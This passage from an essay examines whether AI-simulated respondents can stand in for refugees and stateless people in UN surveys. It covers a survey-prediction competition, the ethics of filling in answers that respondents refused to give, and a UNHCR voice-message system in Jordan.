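A proxy is useful for showing what existing documents contain. It might reveal that a survey question is confusing, or suggest a concern that interviewers should ask about. It cannot report something that no one has written down, which is a serious limit for stateless people, who appear in so few records. It also fails as a representative by Pitkin's standard, because the people it represents did not choose it and cannot replace it, and it bears no consequences if it is wrong.

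Using a proxy to advise on an AI model would also be circular. Amina's avatar software relied on OpenAI's language models. If OpenAI asked Amina how its Model Spec should treat refugees, part of the answer would come from a model OpenAI had already trained to behave as the company wanted.

UN agencies now have a far better test of simulated answers than Amina's 20 questions. In *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues describe SimulacraBench, a competition that UNHCR, UNICEF, the World Bank, a UN behavioural science group and Stanford University launched in August 2026. Teams build systems to predict answers from four UN survey programmes, which cover tens of thousands of people in 15 countries. The organizers warn that a bad system "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number". The survey answers are unreleased, so a model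 cannot have memorized them, and the scoring also rewards systems that accurately estimate their own uncertainty.

The organizers suggest, among other uses, estimating how people would have answered questions they skipped. For a question about food prices this is ordinary statistics, which researchers have long done with simpler methods. But the organizers also mention surveys on whether refugees intend to go home. A refugee may skip that question because she fears who will read the answer, and using a model to supply one would then override her refusal.

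AI can also help agencies hear from refugees who choose to speak. The UN Innovation Network's *Data with Dignity* describes a system from UNHCR's office in Jordan that lets refugees record one-minute messages by phone, WhatsApp or the web. Software transcribes the messages, sorts them by subject and shows staff the main themes. Refugees must first confirm their identity, which may put off anyone with a complaint about UNHCR, and the summary may lose part of what they meant. But a real person chose the subject of each message, and staff can ask that person whether the software got it right.
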